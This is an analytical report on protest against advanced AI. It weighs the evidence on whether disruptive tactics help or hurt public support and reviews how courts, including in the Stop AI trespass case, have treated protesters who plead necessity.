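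Hollywood screenwriters won much clearer limits on AI through a lawful strike. They stopped work for 148 days in 2023, partly because they feared studios would replace them with software. Under their new contract, studios can't make writers use AI and can't treat its output as a writer's work. The strikers could stop productions that depended on them, while Google could easily manage without 50 employees. A strike by a large share of the researchers at an AI company would have far more leverage than a sit-in by a few of them, but no such strike has happened.

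### Policy on advanced AI

Police in Washington arrested student activists in August 2026 after they occupied the entrance to an AI lobby group's office (LaChance, 2026, *Student Activists Arrested After 'Occupying' Entrance to DC Office for AI Lobbyists*). The activists said they had to act "as the scales slide between the people and the billionaires", a complaint more about wealth and power than about extinction. There is no sign that the arrests led to a law or a hearing, or changed what the group lobbies for.

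Protests aimed more directly at advanced AI have done little better. The table compares their main demands with what has happened since.

| Protest | Main demand | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI, 2024–25 | Permanent ban on AGI | No ban |
| Trazzi's hunger strike at DeepMind, 2025 | Public promise to halt development if other companies did | No promise during the strike |
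| PauseAI's London march, February 2026 | Chief executives publicly support a pause | Four companies endorsed a slower pace in September |
| Ban RSI's rally and the blockade at Anthropic, November 2026 | Ban on recursive self-improvement | No ban |
| Callender's hunger strike at Anthropic, from November 2026 | Any one of eight conditions | Strike still going on 2 December |

The companies' endorsement of a slower pace comes closest to what protesters had asked for, although the marchers wanted companies to stop, and the endorsement doesn't commit any of them to that. It followed the Hugging Face break-in, the AI workers' statement and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Any of these is a better explanation than a march of 300 people seven months earlier, but the marches may have made the idea of a pause more familiar.

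California's SB 53, one of the few American laws aimed at the most advanced AI, owes more to inside advocacy than to protest. After Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice, and the new bill drew on their report.

PauseAI has drawn some attention from politicians by lawful means. In June 2025 its British supporters protested outside Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety testing when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter from PauseAI that made the same accusation. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The complaint led to no known change in the law or in Google's practice.

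Civil disobedience over advanced AI has even fewer documented results. It has drawn news coverage, but no legislator or AI company seems to have said it led to a law, a hearing or a commitment.

### How long results take

Stop AI began blocking doors in September 2024, and many successful campaigns had achieved little after two years. At Wyhl, the state premier shelved the reactor eight years after the occupation. British abolitionists set up their national committee in 1787, but Parliament didn't ban the slave trade until 1807 and took about three more decades to abolish slavery itself, according to Transformer. Opponents of data centres have been unusually quick, winning a state-wide moratorium about three years after the first local ones.

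Activists can also misjudge their own results. Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, declared that its direct action had failed. Researchers at Social Change Lab concluded that it had greatly raised the profile of home insulation, and that more moderate groups then won policy changes. If AI blockades are having a similar effect, it might show up first in what PauseAI or a think tank achieves, and the blockaders might not be credited for it.

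Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, finds the campaign to abolish slavery encouraging because it changed public opinion quickly, even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. But if PauseAI, founded in 2023, took as long as the abolitionists to win its first major law, it would win that law in 2043, and many AI protesters think they have only a few years.

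## Whether disruptive protest gains or loses public support

Blockades at AI companies are so small that they have to work mainly by changing minds, and PauseAI expects them to alienate the public. Researchers have tested reactions to disruptive protest many times, mostly with climate protests, and nearly always find that people dislike the protesters. The researchers disagree about whether this dislike extends to the cause and whether more moderate groups benefit.

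### Experiments on disruptive tactics

The best-known evidence against disruption is *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), which reports six experiments. They had 3,399 participants in total, according to the psychology website Psyciencia. Participants learned about a protest, for example by animal rights campaigners or opponents of abortion, that used either moderate tactics or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments, and in five of them people who reacted badly to the tactics also supported the central cause less. Feinberg and colleagues think people judged the extreme tactics immoral, felt less emotional connection to the activists and so stopped identifying with them.

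A sit-in at a company's door mostly affects the company, unlike a highway blockade, which traps uninvolved people. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* is therefore a closer comparison for the AI blockades, because it tested the occupation of an office building. The experiment compared the occupation with a peaceful march, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure, using a representative sample of 8,001 people in France. The researchers published their plan before collecting the data. The extreme protests made people less willing to support the group, join the climate movement or back climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies, with larger drops for more extreme protests.

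In other experiments, people disapproved of disruptive protesters without turning against their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 British adults. People thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property than of activists who held placards, but their support for climate action did not fall. Joly found that people disliked mass obstruction by climate activists but did not significantly change their minds about the activists' goals.

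The French experiment deserves more weight than the two studies by Nylund and his colleagues because it was more than ten times as large as both combined. A small study can easily miss a modest drop in support. However, all these experiments measured people's opinions soon after they learned about a protest, and the effect may fade. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests hurt attitudes to the cause in the short term, but the organisation's research on real protests suggests that such backlash does not last.

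### The radical flank effect

Radical groups can also change how people see the moderates in the same movement. Researchers call this the *radical flank effect*. It is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they discredit the moderates by association.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments, with 2,772 people, which found that a radical group can increase support for a moderate group in the same movement. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that was either moderate or radical. The moderate group held marches. The radical group blocked traffic and office entrances, doused meat trucks with animal blood, and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful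 demonstrations. Average support for the second group was 5.25 among participants who had read about the radical group and 5.01 among those who had read about the moderate one.

The second experiment, with about 1,650 participants, concerned climate groups. In the radical version, the first group damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. With this version, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2, and willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions rose from 48.9 to 53.1.

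Support for the moderates rose only slightly in both experiments, by about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). About 54% of the time, a randomly chosen person who had read about the radicals would support the moderate group more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had not, compared with 50% if the radicals had made no difference. The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, harsh tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about half a standard deviation, from 3.94 to 2.99.

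Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's demands. In the climate experiment, some participants read that the group wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others read that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The group's demands did not significantly affect support for the moderates, so only radical tactics seem to have made the moderates look better.

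The researchers acknowledge that their design favours a positive effect, because participants read about both groups within minutes of each other. Someone who hears about a blockade in March and a petition in June may remember only that the same sort of people were behind both. The descriptions participants read were also neutral, whereas *Do Words Matter* (2026) notes that real coverage of climate activists is often judgemental or biased.

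Later experiments on whether radicals increase support for moderate groups have had mixed results. The large French experiment found no benefit for a moderate group. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, used fictitious newspaper articles about protests. In a British study about a university's catering (485 people), radicals increased support for the moderates. In an American study about fracking (455 people), the radicals lost support themselves without helping the moderates. The Austrian experiment *They're going too far* (1,407 people) suggests one reason for the inconsistency. In that experiment, radicals helped the moderates only when the moderates actively distanced themselves from the radicals.

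### Just Stop Oil

In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil climbed the gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway, and repeatedly stopped traffic. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, an environmental charity that took no part, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for the charity.

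This is the best real-world evidence for a positive radical flank effect, but there was no comparison group of people who hadn't been exposed to news of the blockades. The annual United Nations climate summit also opened that week. People who follow the news would have heard more about both, and the summit may have improved their opinion of environmental charities.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) follows the group from 2022 to 2025 and finds that it was extremely good at getting attention. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a London march at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, yet newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil more often that month.

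Just Stop Oil was much worse at explaining its demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, than at getting noticed. Only about 14% of the articles that mentioned the group also mentioned licences. In April 2022, 19 of 27 Guardian articles about the group stated its demand clearly, but in June 2023 only two of 34 did. The Daily Mail used the word "eco-zealots" in nearly a third of its articles about the group. In a small survey in July 2023, 83% of 250 people had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 could say roughly what it was demanding.

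The protests probably helped make licences a political issue. Newspapers published 106 articles mentioning oil or gas licences in March 2023 and 1,304 that August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. The government's decision to issue new licences that summer must explain much of the increase, but ministers brought the protesters into the argument by calling the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

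Only 16% of the public had a favourable view of Just Stop Oil, but concern about climate change barely moved. Support for a ban on new oil and gas licences fell in the summer of 2023 and had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the fall to the government's campaign for the licences, because support fell mainly among Conservative voters and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. They conclude that the group had no discernible effect on opinion about climate change or licences. But the group may have harmed protesters in general, since the government cited it to justify stricter laws on protest.

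Social Change Lab had found much the same in April 2022. It commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, before, during and after an earlier wave of protests, and support for climate policies did not fall. Its *Do disruptive protests work?* reports a more favourable result from polls in Britain, Sweden and Germany, where disruptive climate protests appeared to move voters towards parties with stronger climate policies.

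Some of these researchers are close to the movements they study. Two of the three who wrote the Just Stop Oil study had belonged to other disobedient climate groups. Ostarek is research director at Social Change Lab, which, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, has taken money from the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive protest. These ties are a reason to want independent replications, but Social Change Lab has also published results that activists would not have wanted. For example, after the group Animal Rising disrupted Britain's biggest horse race in 2023, Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the protest got people talking about animals, but the evidence on whether it improved attitudes toward animals was mixed.

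### Nonviolence, violence and votes in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow measured how protest affected votes in American presidential elections. He compared counties within 100 miles of a Black-led protest in the two years before an election with similar counties farther away. In counties that were at least 90% white, nearby nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

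Violence might have broken out mostly in places that were turning against the Democrats anyway, so Wasow also compared counties by rainfall. After the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests. People are less likely to riot in the rain, and rain falls regardless of how a county is about to vote, so comparing wet and dry counties is a little like choosing at random where violence would occur. Using this method, he estimated that violence lowered the Democrats' vote share by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in mostly white counties that November. Rain before the assassination, or later in April when few protests took place, had no clear relation to the vote, which supports the claim that violence caused the loss. When Wasow simulated the election without the violence, the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the runs.

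Newspaper coverage appears to have mattered. Front pages tended to cover civil rights when protests were peaceful and riots when protests were violent. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, the year of the Birmingham protests and the March on Washington.

These results give AI protesters of every kind a strong reason to avoid violence. PauseAI can't use them to argue for staying within the law, because Wasow compared nonviolence with violence, not lawful protest with civil disobedience, and the civil rights movement's nonviolent protests included sit-ins that broke the law.

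Findings from the civil rights era are a weaker guide to what a sit-in at an AI company would achieve. Civil rights protesters gained sympathy partly because police and mobs attacked them in front of cameras, whereas the San Francisco police gave the people in Anthropic's doorway tickets and court dates. Harsher treatment might not help. When researchers in Germany told people about the government's strict response to Last Generation, a climate group that blocked roads, support for the group did not rise. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos cautions against applying Wasow's findings to the present, because racial tension was near its peak in the 1960s and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues had previously found that the violent unrest in Los Angeles in 1992 made local voters more willing to support some education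 measures.

### Why the results can all be true

Whether a disruptive protest appears to gain or lose public support depends on what researchers measure. A nurse who arrives late for a shift because climate protesters have blocked the road may loathe them, yet still support a carbon tax and decide that Friends of the Earth is sensible by comparison. She may also talk about oil licences for the first time, then vote the way she always has. A researcher who asked whether she liked the protesters would call the blockade a failure, while one who counted conversations about oil would call it a success.

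The table sets out what the main studies of disruptive or radical tactics found about the protesters, their cause and more moderate groups.

| Study | Participants | Support for the protesters | Support for the cause | Support for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399 | Fell | Fell in five of six experiments | Not tested |
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 | Fell | No change found | Rose slightly |
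| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | Fell | Fell | No change found |
| Nylund and colleagues | 689 | Fell | No change found | Not tested |
| Dasch and colleagues | 940 | Fell in the US study | Not tested | Rose in the UK study |
| *They're going too far* | 1,407 | Not tested | Not tested | Rose if they distanced themselves |
| Ostarek and colleagues | About 1,400 | Not the main question | Not the main question | Rose slightly |

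The French researchers and Simpson and colleagues both asked about climate policy and got different answers, so the findings on support for the cause do conflict. Different countries, tactics and sample sizes may explain this. The rest of the disagreement is mostly about which kind of support matters. Public dislike hurts a movement that needs donations and volunteers, but it may not matter to one that wants a single vote in parliament, provided the dislike doesn't spread to the law it is asking for.

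Attention also helps an obscure movement more than a famous one. Feinberg and his co-authors have suggested that a little-known movement might consider more extreme action at first and become more moderate as it grows. This advice depends on people forgiving the early tactics, and the experiments did not test whether they would.

### Chenoweth and Stephan's campaigns

Stop AI cites research in favour of nonviolence by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns to remove governments, end occupations or win territory between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Their main explanation is that nonviolent campaigns attract many more people, because students, parents and pensioners can join a boycott or a march much more easily than a guerrilla army. A large and varied crowd also makes soldiers more likely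 to refuse to shoot and officials more likely to change sides.

A dictator falls when enough soldiers and civil servants stop obeying, but a ban on recursive self-improvement needs legislators to pass a law and officials who can enforce it. The closest equivalent in AI to soldiers defecting would be engineers refusing to work, and a few protesters blocking a doorway can't cause that the way a national uprising can split an army.

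The comparison also can't settle the argument between Stop AI and PauseAI, because it is between nonviolent and violent campaigns. A sit-in and a permitted march are both nonviolent, so the 53% figure is no evidence that blocking doors works better than holding signs outside.

The *3.5% rule* comes from Chenoweth's later observation that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011, and has warned against treating the figure as a guarantee. Few campaigns got that big, so the rule rests on a small number of cases, and most successful nonviolent campaigns won with fewer people. High turnout may also be more a sign that a campaign is winning than a cause of its success, because a movement that can bring 3.5% of a country onto the streets probably has the sympathy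 of many more people, including some in the government.

Getting 3.5% of Americans to protest for a single cause is hard but conceivable. YouGov's *Protests* (2026) surveyed 1,140 American adults, and 10% said they had attended a protest of some kind in the past year. But even if millions protest, an elected government can wait for the next election and survive, which a dictator may be unable to do.

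Critics have also questioned how Chenoweth and Stephan classified campaigns. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argues that many campaigns they counted as nonviolent included riots or fights with police, and that strictly peaceful campaigns succeeded less often than the headline figure suggests. If he is right, these statistics use a looser standard of nonviolence than the one Stop AI has promised to keep.

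Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that about 65% of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% had since 2010. Only about 8% of violent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, so nonviolence's relative advantage had grown even though most nonviolent campaigns failed. Chenoweth blames smaller crowds, governments that have learned how to divide movements, and too much reliance on street demonstrations over strikes and other forms of non-cooperation. AI protesters have also relied mainly on demonstrations so far, and these have been very small.

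### Whether PauseAI could benefit from Stop AI

A positive radical flank effect requires a moderate group that people know and can tell apart from the radicals. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for half a century when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25. PauseAI began in 2023 and describes its resources as "remarkably thin". Most Americans have probably never heard of it, so they can't come to prefer it to a more radical group.

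People who have heard of PauseAI may confuse it with Stop AI because the names are similar. After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, the headline of Goldman's article named both organisations as "anti-AI groups facing questions". The article explained how they differ, but many people read only headlines. Opponents of regulation would have good reason to encourage the confusion.

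The Austrian experiment suggests that PauseAI's rule against law-breaking should help it, but only if the public hears about the rule. According to Transformer, both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned violence after a reported threat led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices. To set itself apart, PauseAI would therefore have to say publicly that it also opposes peaceful blockades.

The moderates who gain from disruptive protest might be politicians or AI companies rather than PauseAI. If protesters demand a permanent ban on AGI, a senator with a bill on safety testing looks more moderate, and so does an AI company that promises to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic is far better known than PauseAI, so a blockade could increase support for the company it was meant to embarrass, although nobody has tested this.

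Stop AI may also lose more support over its demands than over its tactics. In the first experiment by Simpson and colleagues, support for a group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when it demanded an end to all use of animals, about twice the drop caused by radical tactics. Stop AI wants governments to destroy existing models, which would take away a tool that hundreds of millions of people use. The demand "Ban RSI" would let people keep the AI they have, so the same sit-in might provoke less hostility if protesters held it for that demand.

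Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so AI protesters have less need than most movements to persuade people that there is a problem. Attention could help them win public support for a particular law, but journalists can easily cover a protest without explaining its demand, as they did with Just Stop Oil. "Recursive self-improvement" is also much harder to understand at a glance than "stop oil". AI protesters have more to lose as well, because a backlash against the cause would shrink an existing majority.

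### A test with AI protest

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how people react to different tactics in AI protest. Recent research has looked at messages and policies instead:

- Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. All four groups responded well to a message that began with present harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in and finally to future catastrophes.
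- *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) examines which AI risks might move the public to act.
- *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people whether they supported "public campaigns to slow down AI development". It averaged the answers with two questions about government regulation, and a public campaign could mean anything from a petition to a blockade.

Social Change Lab's director wrote in the Manifund proposal that there was "virtually no empirical research" on how to mobilise people around AI governance. The proposed experiments would compare messages about different harms, such as job losses and extinction, but would not compare marches with blockades. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), the organisation described resistance to AI as scattered and local compared with the climate movement. This may be why so few researchers have studied it.

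A better experiment would randomly assign each participant to one of six news reports:

- AI news that mentions no protest
- A lawful march
- A sit-in at an AI company's door
- The same sit-in, with PauseAI criticising it
- The same sit-in, described in a hostile tone
- A hunger strike

All participants would then read the same description of PauseAI. Researchers would ask separately for their views of the protesters, PauseAI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, and ask how much AI matters to their vote. They would repeat the questions a month later. They could also invite participants to email a legislator, because sending an email shows more commitment than answering a survey question.

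The experiment would need about 800 people per report, or 4,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. The Manifund proposal budgets for about 1,600 people and eight versions of the message. That allows at most 200 people per version, enough to reliably detect only effects about twice as large as that.

Researchers would also need to study a real protest, because experiments make participants read about a sit-in they might otherwise never notice. Activists often announce protests in advance, so a polling company could interview the same people before and after one, and do the same in a month without a protest for comparison. The polling should start in the San Francisco Bay Area, where more people are likely to hear about the protest, because a national poll would probably detect no change in opinion.

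## How courts have treated protesters who claim necessity

Stop AI hoped that jurors who heard how dangerous AI might be would acquit its members under the *necessity defence*. A hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard has a good claim to this defence, but protesters have rarely won with it in American courts. In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, the first member of Stop AI to stand trial there.

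### The defence in California

Under California's standard jury instruction, defendants must show that:

- They acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil.
- They had no adequate legal alternative.
- Their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they were trying to prevent.
- They believed at the time that the acts were necessary.
- A reasonable person would have believed so too.
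- They had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

Local News Matters lists the first five conditions in an article about another protest trial. Defendants have to prove that every condition probably holds, so the defense fails if they can't prove any one of them.

Someone who chained an AI company's doors could meet some of these conditions fairly easily. AI protesters did not create the danger they fear, and chaining a door puts few people at risk, especially when the building is closed, as KQED reported OpenAI's offices were on the Saturday Stop AI chained their doors. Kaufmyn's fear also seems sincere. She told reporters that she and the other defendants saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years".

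But the closed offices make it harder to argue that the chain was necessary. Locking an empty building for an afternoon delays AI research very little, and the defendants said they were taking their case to trial to raise awareness. A prosecutor could argue that they chained the door to send a message, which the necessity defence does not cover. Jurors might well agree that a reasonable person would be afraid, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But they would also have to agree that a reasonable person would have thought the chain necessary to prevent extinction, which is much harder to believe.

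The hardest requirements for protesters to meet are that the harm is imminent and that they had no legal alternative. A dam that engineers know will burst in two years is a grave danger, but people downstream have time to sue, lobby and call the newspapers. Protesters reply that AI could pass a point of no return long before anyone dies, and that chaining a door shut would be useless after that. This is a serious argument about AI, but to accept it, judges would have to extend a defence they developed for emergencies such as blizzards and fires.

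Legal alternatives have also become easier to identify. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that in November 2026 four nonprofits sued five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to freeze the development of the most advanced systems. They filed 21 months after the protest in which the door was chained, so Kaufmyn can't be blamed for not waiting for their suit. A prosecutor could still ask why Stop AI had not filed one itself.

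### The federal rule

Federal judges in the western states have barred most protesters from using the necessity defence. In 1989 about thirty people entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, splashed fake blood and obstructed the staff to protest against American involvement in El Salvador. Three of them appealed against their convictions, and in *United States v. Schoon* (1991) the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that necessity is never available for indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not the target of the protest.

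The judges gave three main reasons. A lawful policy adopted by an elected government cannot count as a harm that citizens may break the law to prevent. Obstructing a tax office could not end the policy on El Salvador, because only the government could. And people can always petition Congress, even if Congress is unlikely to agree.

AI protesters don't object to trespass law itself, so under *Schoon* they could not plead necessity however great the danger. But the ruling interprets federal law and does not bind California's courts, which tried Kaufmyn. Its reasoning also applies less well to protests against a private company. OpenAI's research is not a government policy, and closing a laboratory would directly stop some of the activity protesters fear, unlike closing a tax office. The point about Congress is harder to answer, because Stop AI wants a ban that only governments can impose.

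### Planning as evidence against an emergency

California's judges have reached much the same result without a blanket rule. On 30 April 2026, a state appeals court ruled in the case of Wayne Hsiung, a co-founder of the animal rights group Direct Action Everywhere, whose members had entered a chicken farm and a duck farm in Sonoma County. The judges rejected the necessity defense as a matter of law, according to the lawyer John Simpson in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a vet and trained groups for different tasks, which did not look like a response to an emergency. Hsiung had also not used a California law that lets private citizens bring complaints of animal cruelty to officials.

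The court did reverse two of Hsiung's convictions, because the trial judge should have let jurors consider whether he honestly but wrongly believed that necessity made the trespass lawful. That mistake can be a defence to crimes that require a particular intention, such as trespassing in order to interfere with a business. Hsiung had obtained opinions from a law professor and a former prosecutor, which helped him on those two counts, although the judges treated them as a sign of planning when they considered necessity. His conviction for refusing to leave private property stands, since that offence requires no particular intention.

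Civil disobedience is open by definition, and Rawls wanted people who disobey the law to give fair notice. That openness makes it harder to defend in court under the Hsiung ruling, because a sit-in that activists announce and rehearse weeks ahead is unlikely to qualify as necessity. Kaufmyn had a slightly stronger argument than Hsiung on legal alternatives, because California has no equivalent complaint procedure for someone who thinks an AI company is about to kill everyone.

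The defendants in another San Francisco trial seemed aware of the problem. In April 2024 protesters stopped southbound traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge for about four hours over the war in Gaza. Seven of them went on trial in May 2026, accused of felony conspiracy, false imprisonment and other offences carrying up to 14 or 15 years in prison. The first two to testify said they had planned little and had already tried other ways to stop the killing. Conrad De Jesus had written to his congressional representative, spoken at council meetings and marched. The prosecutor found it hard to believe that he had ended up chained to others on the bridge without discussing it beforehand.

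Local News Matters reported on the trial while the defence was still calling witnesses, so its account does not include the verdict. The two defendants explained their motives to the jury at length, and one described a video of a father caring for a daughter injured in an air strike.

### The Stop AI case

San Francisco prosecutors first charged Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter over blockades in September and October 2024. Stop AI advertised a trial for 6 January 2025 and said the two men would plead necessity, but the case did not reach a jury that winter.

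On 22 February 2025, Reichstadter announced outside OpenAI's headquarters that people have "the right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. He then locked a steel chain through the front door handles, and Kaufmyn and others sat down in front. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told them they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut off the chain.

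The case drew national attention that November, when an investigator from the Public Defender's Office climbed onto a theatre stage during a talk by Altman and served him with a subpoena to testify. According to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*, the office had already tried several times to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through its website. Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena, and a judge threw it out in December.

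Levy reported in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* that a hearing on 21 November ended with the trial rescheduled for 5 December, and that the court then moved it to 29 January. Kirchner missed the November hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. On 4 December, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away, and the county jail held him without bail. Stop AI had originally planned to keep returning until a court held its protesters without bail.

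In the end Kaufmyn faced the jury alone. On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney announced that jurors had convicted her on all four counts:

- interfering with a business
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business
- unlawful assembly
- refusing to disperse

Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first count "because of first amendment issues", her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF. That left three convictions, although some later news reports still listed all four.

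Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail. Begert sentenced her to 14 days and required her to serve seven, plus fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She reported to jail in August, aged 69, and journalists described her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had already spent time in the same jail, but as a defendant awaiting trial.

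Kirchner and Reichstadter were still awaiting trial over the blockades when Begert sentenced Kaufmyn. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order at the next court date but did not announce an appeal against the convictions.

### What the jury heard about AI

The court made a significant concession by letting Stuart Russell testify. He could not tell the jurors who had chained the door, so his testimony was relevant mainly to whether Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable. Judge Begert therefore probably let her present at least part of a necessity defence.

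It is less clear whether the judge told the jurors that they could acquit Kaufmyn on grounds of necessity. Judges sometimes hear the evidence for necessity and then decide it is too weak to put to a jury. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that Kaufmyn did not know before the trial whether she would get the defence. An Israeli news report, ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), described the jury as unpersuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. That suggests the jurors did consider necessity, but ynet was relying on American and British coverage.

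Russell had less freedom that spring in a federal courtroom across the bay, where he was due to testify for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude him, and its lawyers called his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him appear but barred him from discussing "extinction" or "catastrophe", as reported in NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The ruling was sensible because a dispute between former business partners could be settled without knowing whether AI will kill everyone. A necessity defence, by contrast, makes the size of the danger relevant, which is one reason activists like it.

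Stop AI had promoted the case as the first time a jury of ordinary people would be asked about the threat of extinction. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". But it is poor evidence of what ordinary people think about AI risk, because the jurors had to decide whether she was guilty. They could have believed everything Russell said and still convicted her on the grounds that she could have protested on the pavement, or that chaining a closed office would not save anyone.

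### Acquittals in Norfolk and France

Defendants have done better where the legal test is easier to meet. The 28 Greenpeace activists who destroyed genetically modified maize in Norfolk in 1999 relied on Britain's Criminal Damage Act 1971, which gives people a lawful excuse for damaging property if they honestly believe that other property needs immediate protection and that their actions are reasonable. The belief does not have to be correct or well founded. Greenpeace argued that pollen from the trial would contaminate neighbouring crops. In April 2000 a jury acquitted the activists of theft but could not agree on criminal damage, and in September a second jury acquitted them of that charge.

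In 2008 another jury accepted a similar argument about a much more distant danger. Five Greenpeace activists had climbed the chimney of Kingsnorth, a coal power station in Kent, and painted on it, while a sixth helped from the ground. The climate scientist James Hansen testified about the property that global warming would destroy, much as Russell later testified for Kaufmyn. The jury acquitted all six. A California jury must decide whether a reasonable person would have thought the act necessary, so a defendant's sincerity and a famous expert count for less there.

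British judges have since become much less willing to accept such defences. In 2024 the Court of Appeal largely ruled out a related one, in which climate protesters had claimed that the owners of damaged buildings would have consented to the damage if they had understood the climate crisis.

In France, professional judges decide these cases without a jury. The French penal code excuses an act that is necessary to protect people or property from a present or imminent danger, provided the response is proportionate. In December 2005 a court in Orléans acquitted 49 crop-pullers on this ground, but an appeals court convicted them six months later. France's highest court rejected the defence in another crop-pulling case in February 2007. Some trial judges still accepted it, including those in Chartres who in June 2008 acquitted the people who had pulled up maize at Poinville.

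In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the activists who destroyed experimental vines in Colmar because it thought officials had authorised the field trial unlawfully, rather than on grounds of necessity. France's highest court quashed that decision the next year.

Protesters who pulled up crops had a big advantage over AI protesters in claiming necessity, because pulling up a flowering maize plant stops it shedding pollen. The danger is also close and easy to describe. Chaining an AI company's door shut doesn't stop its models, which run in data centres hundreds of miles away.

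### What a trial can do for a movement

Even an acquittal would not have given Stop AI a right to keep blocking doors. A jury's verdict does not bind other courts, so after another blockade police could still have removed the activists and prosecutors could have charged them again. Appeals courts do make binding law, but prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so a movement usually has to lose at trial before it can win a binding ruling. Hsiung's case shows the risk, because his appeal produced a ruling that other protesters now have to overcome.

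A trial can put people under oath who would never agree to a debate. Stop AI got Russell to testify but not Altman, whose testimony would have been far more newsworthy. The nonprofits' lawsuit may uncover more, because civil courts can order companies to hand over internal documents.

Publicity was probably the main benefit of the Stop AI case, though the trial itself attracted little. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to turn up after receiving the group's press release on the first day. Journalists were much more interested in Kaufmyn's jailing. She spoke from her cell to a national audience in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. A human rights group condemned her imprisonment, and Khan (2026) noted in *AI Safety Protester Jailed* that supporters were calling her the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk".

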